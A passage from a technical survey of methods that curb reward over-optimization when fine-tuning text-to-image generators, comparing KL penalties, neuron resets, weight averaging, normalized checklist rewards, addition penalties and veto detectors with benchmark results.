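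One would expect this result from dimensions that describe style. Personal weights could help with faithfulness if one of the dimensions measured it. In a simulation with five invented users, Bai and colleagues used the CLIP score as one of five dimensions, and the fitted weights predicted about 90% of new choices. If a real user cared about the number of boats, their personal reward could then take it into account. But the weights are fitted to past votes, so if a user often overlooked missing objects in beautiful pictures, their reward would give little weight to missing objects too.

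### Setting the weights

Separate ratings record that one boat picture is more beautiful and the other more faithful. To train a generator on a single reward, someone must still decide how much each quality counts. Suppose the striking picture leads by 0.3 in beauty and the plain one by 0.5 in faithfulness. If faithfulness has weight w and beauty has weight 1 − w, the plain picture wins whenever w is above 0.375. A poster designer might reasonably set w at 0.2, and a story illustrator might reasonably set it at 0.8.

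VisionReward fits its weights to overall choices, which brings back the trade-off that the separate ratings had avoided. If HPD v2's instructions made raters overvalue appeal, the fitted weights will overvalue it too. MPS has much the same problem when a developer uses its overall score. Training only on pairs where the dimensions don't conflict avoids weighing them against each other, but it gives the generator no guidance when it can't improve both. Personal weights set the trade-off from the user's history, but the same person may want a poster today and an illustration tomorrow.

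More data can make any of these weights more precise, but a developer still has to decide whether to favour the raters' average taste, the user's past taste or the words of the current prompt.

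## Corrections to the training objective

A developer can also keep the reward model as it is and change how training uses it. Early proposals limited how far training could optimize a single reward. Newer ones combine a preference score with other rewards, so that training rewards the generator less for making images more attractive but less faithful to the prompt.

### Penalties for leaving the original generator

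In the simple model, a stronger KL penalty shrinks a loss of faithfulness but can't turn it into a gain. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, tested how much protection it gives in practice. Their method has the generator make two images for a prompt, then adjusts the network towards

log(growth of A) − log(growth of B) = (r(A) − r(B)) / β

An image's growth is its probability under the trained generator divided by its probability under the original one. The strength of the penalty is β. If image A scores one point higher than image B, A's growth should be 2.7 times B's at β = 1 and 7.4 times B's at β = 0.5.

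One experiment used DDPO and PRDP to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward and the names of 45 animals as prompts. DDPO, which has no KL penalty, and PRDP with a weak one (β = 0.1) both made similar images for every animal. With a stronger penalty (β = 10), PRDP made images that were more attractive than the original generator's and still showed the right animals.

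This result is little evidence about counts or positions, because a one-word prompt doesn't specify them. Deng and colleagues also measured the match with the prompt using PickScore and HPSv2, which both reward looks too. When they trained on those two preference models, they set β to 0.00003 or less. PickScore and HPSv2 use a smaller scale than the aesthetic predictor, but not nearly small enough to explain the difference, so the setting that protected faithfulness was much stricter than the one they chose for their main runs.

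Recent projects use the penalty sparingly. Ban, Xie and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and zero for FLUX.1-dev. Ban, Hsu and colleagues used 0.0001 for FLUX.2-dev and 0.001 for Ideogram 4. The training methods differ, so these weights aren't directly comparable with one another or with PRDP's. Ban, Hsu and colleagues also keep the best of five saved versions, which is a form of early stopping.

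### Resetting neurons

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, looked for the cause of over-optimization in the critic, a small value network that their method, TDPO, trains alongside the generator. The critic estimates a reward for each half-finished picture, so the generator gets feedback at every denoising step and not just at the end.

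As training went on, more of the critic's neurons became dormant, meaning they produced no output. Reinforcement learning researchers had previously treated dormant neurons as a defect and recommended resetting them to fresh starting values. In TDPO, resetting them made over-optimization worse, while resetting the active neurons reduced it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that active neurons retain patterns learned early in training, and that dormant ones keep the critic from fitting a flawed reward too closely.

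The paper measured over-optimization by training on the aesthetic predictor and tracking the ImageReward score. On this test, resetting active neurons worked better than a KL penalty. But ImageReward is itself a preference model, so a rise in its score doesn't prove that the images match their prompts. The paper also shows better results for prompts such as "Four wolves in the park", though only as examples.

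The technique has little use in the newer methods discussed here. Flow-GRPO, for example, has no critic and so no critic neurons to reset.

### Averaging separately trained generators

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained a separate copy of a model on each reward and then averaged the copies' weights:

averaged weights = (1 − λ) × weights of copy 1 + λ × weights of copy 2

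The developer can choose λ after training and change it without retraining. Averaging the weights of the two copies works because both start from the same pretrained network and stay close to it. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense.

For their image experiment, Rame and colleagues used two models of aesthetic taste as rewards, one of them trained partly on manga. The averaged generators achieved better combinations of the two scores than generators trained on a mixture of both rewards. With λ at 0.1 or 0.2, the average even beat the first copy on that copy's own reward. Since both rewards measured beauty, the experiment doesn't show whether averaging can reconcile beauty with faithfulness. Developers still use averaging, and Ban, Hsu and colleagues apply it in the last step of their recipe.

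### Why a plain sum of rewards can fail

The main approach now is to train on a reward for faithfulness, usually a checklist score, as well as the preference score. The simplest way to combine the two is to add them, but then each reward's influence depends on how much it varies among images for the same prompt. If the standard deviation among those images is 2.0 for preference scores and 0.1 for checklist scores, preference has twenty times as much influence as the checklist, even though the developer gave both the same weight.

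The table shows two images from such a group, with invented scores relative to the group's average.

| Image | Preference | Checklist | Plain sum | Sum after normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking, with one boat | +2.0 | −0.1 | +1.9 | 0 |
| Plainer, with two boats | −1.0 | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.5 |

With the plain sum, training favours the striking image with one boat. The developer could multiply the checklist score by 20, but the right multiplier differs between prompts and changes during training. The last column comes from normalizing each reward before adding:

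advantage = w₁ × (preference − average) / standard deviation + w₂ × (checklist − average) / standard deviation

The program computes each average and standard deviation over the group of images for one prompt, and measures each score in units of its own standard deviation. The weights w₁ and w₂ are both set to 1 here.

Ban, Xie and colleagues took this technique from *GDPO* (2026), which addresses a related loss of information. Suppose a group of two outputs is scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and one output fails both. If the other passes one test, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it passes both, they are 0 and 2. Normalizing the totals gives advantages of −1 and +1 in either case. Normalizing the scores on each test before adding them gives the better output +1 for passing one test and +2 for passing both. *GDPO*'s experiments include training models to call software tools, and *APE* (2026)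 applies the technique to a model that rewrites prompts for image generators.

Normalizing within a group magnifies small differences when most images score the same. If 23 of 24 images pass all 20 questions and the last one fails a single question, such as whether it contains a boat, that image's checklist advantage is −4.8. This large penalty is useful if the boat is really missing, but harmful if the judge overlooked it.

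### Results for a checklist combined with PickScore

When Ban, Xie and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and the checklist score together, the checklist score rose by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on either reward alone had slightly lowered the other, and training on the checklist alone had raised the checklist score by only 6.8%. Adding PickScore may have helped because it also rewards faithfulness to some extent and can distinguish between images that the checklist scores equally. The larger gain could also be due to chance. The researchers repeated some of their tests with new images from the same trained generators, but this doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

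The table shows the percentage of checklist questions passed with the combined reward and with two alternatives on Arena-T2I Hard, which has very long prompts, and on the easier DPG-Bench.

| Generator | Training | Long prompts | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium | None | 32.8 | 89.4 |
| SD3.5 Medium | Four preference-type rewards | 32.2 | 88.7 |
| SD3.5 Medium | DreamSync | 35.1 | 89.1 |
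| SD3.5 Medium | PickScore and checklist | 40.5 | 91.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 44.6 | 90.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Four preference-type rewards | 46.1 | 90.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | DreamSync | 49.2 | 91.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore and checklist | 52.9 | 93.5 |

The DPG-Bench figures are the best evidence in either Arena paper that a combined reward makes generators more faithful. FLUX.1-dev failed about a third fewer of the benchmark's requirements after training. Another team wrote the benchmark, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was not the model that answered the questions in training. Both are vision-language models, though, and a generator could learn to exploit mistakes they share.

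Adding more rewards of the same kind did not help. The second row for each generator combines PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained on several kinds of human judgement. SD3.5 Medium trained with this combination won only 38% of model-judged comparisons with the untrained generator. Ban, Xie and colleagues think that the four scores share a bias towards beauty and that combining them amplifies it.

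DreamSync is a simpler method that uses no reinforcement learning. The generator makes eight images per prompt, and DreamSync discards those that score below the median on either PickScore or the checklist. It then trains the generator on the most faithful remaining image for each prompt. On FLUX.1-dev, this achieved more than half of the combined reward's gain on long prompts.

### A plain sum that was more faithful

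One of the paper's tests gives only mixed support for normalizing rewards. Ban, Xie and colleagues trained SD3.5 Medium on the same two rewards, once with a plain sum and once with normalized rewards, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the images. The normalized version won overall, but only by 51.3% to 48.7%, and the plain sum won on faithfulness by 57.2% to 42.8%.

This doesn't contradict the arithmetic above, because normalizing can shift the balance between the rewards in either direction. In a plain sum, the reward that varies more has more influence, and in this test that may have been the checklist. Some programs output PickScore on a very small scale. In the PRDP experiments, for example, training raised it only from 0.218 to 0.270. If the scores in this test varied as little, a plain sum would have put most of the weight on faithfulness, and normalizing would have moved some of it back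 to looks.

The faithfulness result is also rough, because the researchers inferred the winner from keywords in the judge's written reasoning, and this method failed for 30–40% of the judgements.

The same trade-off appeared when the researchers replaced PickScore with checklist questions about beauty, such as whether the colours were harmonious. The version trained with PickScore won slightly more often overall, but the all-checklist version won 60.3% of comparisons on faithfulness. A flat checklist that mixed questions about beauty and faithfulness, based on an earlier method called RubricRL, also beat the PickScore version on faithfulness, winning 54.8% of comparisons. Ban, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their recipe is a compromise and doesn't maximise faithfulness.

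### Penalizing unrequested additions

A checklist of requested content can also make images worse. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and a checklist put a solid wooden horse on the table as well. The extra horse makes the requested toys easier to recognise, but it contradicts the prompt.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues therefore wrote a second checklist to detect things in the image that the user didn't want. It covers explicit exclusions, the background, the style, and prominent objects or decoration that the prompt doesn't mention. Each unwanted addition lowers the image's score.

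Applying the penalty to every prompt goes too far. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be happy to see flowers beside it. In one example, the penalty removed harmless background details and left a flat white field. The researchers had a language model sort the 10,000 training prompts by how much freedom they leave:

| Label | Number of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
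| Strict | 3,140 | "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" |
| Neutral | 4,443 | A scene of Seattle in the style of Richard Scarry, with the Space Needle, a ferry and Pike Place Market |
| Open | 2,405 | "cat in red moccasins" |

The penalty applies only to strict prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 400 other prompts by hand as strict or not, and the model's labels matched theirs on 89.5%. The model missed 22 of the 122 prompts they considered strict, and labelled 20 others strict that they did not. At that rate, nearly a fifth of strict prompts would get no protection against additions.

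### Detectors that cancel preference reward

The last part of the recipe deals with the stray text and the drift towards photographs that Ban, Hsu and colleagues had seen in failed images. A vision-language model checks each training image for garbled text. If the prompt asks for a style other than photography, the model also compares the image with one from the untrained generator and picks the one that looks more like a photograph. It does this twice, swapping the order of the images the second time.

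The obvious way to use these detectors would be to reward images that pass. But then the generator could earn points for passing, which gives it a new target to exploit. Instead, the detectors work as a veto:

- If a detector finds a fault and the normalized preference score is positive, the program sets that score to zero.
- If the preference score is already zero or negative, it stays the same.
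- If no detector finds a fault, nothing changes.

An image with a preference score of +1.5 and a checklist score of +0.5 has a total of 2.0 without garbled text and 0.5 with it. An image with a preference score of −0.5 would keep that preference score either way. The generator therefore can't gain from a fault through the preference model, and it gets no bonus for avoiding one.

The total reward, with all weights equal to 1, is

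total = preference after any veto + checklist + penalty score (strict prompts only)

Ban, Hsu and colleagues normalize each of the three scores across the whole batch of 1,152 images, rather than within each group of 24. They then subtract the group's average total from each image's total and divide by the standard deviation of the batch. A group with nearly equal scores therefore has less effect than one with large differences, and mistakes are magnified less.

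Finally, they average the weights of two copies, one trained with the detectors and one without. This is the rewarded-soups technique, but with two combined rewards instead of two measures of beauty.

### What each part contributed

The table shows the percentage of 1,000 Arena prompts on which the trained FLUX.2-dev beat its untrained version. The preference reward was either the Arena preference model or PickScore, and two vision-language models judged the images.

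| Reward | Arena model, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and checklist | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| With penalty on all prompts | 60.5 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 49.9 |
| With penalty on strict prompts | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| With strict penalty, and detectors as an added reward | 52.6 | 41.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| With strict penalty, and detectors as a veto | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
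| Average of the versions with and without the veto | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Restricting the penalty to strict prompts improved the results in all four columns, although the difference under GPT-5.4 with the Arena model is too small to be meaningful.

Using the detectors as a veto worked clearly better than adding them to the reward (63.5% to 52.6% in the first column). But the version with no detectors did about as well as the veto version, so the results show that a veto does less harm than an added reward, not that the detectors raise the overall win rate.

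They did change what the generator was good at. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with the veto and 3% without it, while faithfulness accounted for 16% with the veto and 9% without it. This difference may be why averaging the two copies helped. Each copy lost clearly to the untrained generator on more than 200 prompts, but only 92 of those prompts were common to both.

More preference labels also helped once the other rewards were in place. With the strict penalty and no detectors, an Arena preference model trained on 10,000 votes gave a win rate of 53.7%, one trained on 100,000 gave 60.7%, and the full model gave 64.2%. The full model was trained on more than 50 times as many votes as the 100,000-vote model but added only 3.5 points.

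Ban, Hsu and colleagues tested an existing recipe that uses a plain weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the CLIP score, with checks of objects and written words at some stages. Its images won only 29% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 40% of those judged by GPT-5.4. Since the rewards also differ, the result can't be attributed to the summing alone.

### Public votes on the trained generators

Ban, Hsu and colleagues also entered their generators in Arena's public vote. FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1,133 points to 1,190 with the strict penalty and no detectors, and to 1,202 after averaging. The total gain of 69 points means voters would choose the trained version over the original about 60% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 13 to 14 points, so the gain is too large to be chance. Ideogram 4 rose from 1,204 to 1,224, which made it the highest-ranked open generator in early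 September 2026, but this gain is only a little larger than its margin of error.

These votes are strong evidence that people like the images more, but weak evidence about faithfulness, for the same reasons as the leaderboard. The preference model also learned from Arena votes, and the training prompts came from Arena users, so the generator was trained towards the tastes of the people who then judged it.

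The model-judged comparisons have a similar limitation, because the judge's overall verdict covers both faithfulness and looks. In the run without detectors, composition accounted for 65% of the wins, style for 16% and faithfulness for 9%. Composition may include arrangements that the prompt asked for, so faithfulness's share could be higher. Still, the wins do not seem to come mainly from including everything the user requested.

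The judges can also disagree sharply. When Ideogram 4 was trained on the Arena preference model, a checklist and text accuracy, the trained version won 40% of the comparisons judged by Gemini and 58% of those judged by GPT-5.4. That 18-point gap is larger than most of the differences between recipes. Adding the strict penalty brought both win rates above 50%.

For each run, the researchers chose the best of five saved versions using the same 1,000 prompts on which they reported results, so the published win rates are somewhat too high. They also tested the chosen versions of FLUX.2-dev on 791 prompts from another source. The averaged generator still won 60.1% of comparisons, down from 66.0%. The strict penalty made little difference on these prompts, with a win rate of 56.3% against 55.6% for preference and checklist alone. Ban, Hsu and colleagues think these prompts were simpler and tested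 faithfulness less.

The margins of error also leave out variation between training runs. A language model wrote the checklist questions, and no person audited them. If a question misstates the prompt, training rewards the generator for following the question instead of the prompt. The most useful next test would be to have people write and answer the checklists for FLUX.2-dev's images from before and after training, without knowing which were which.
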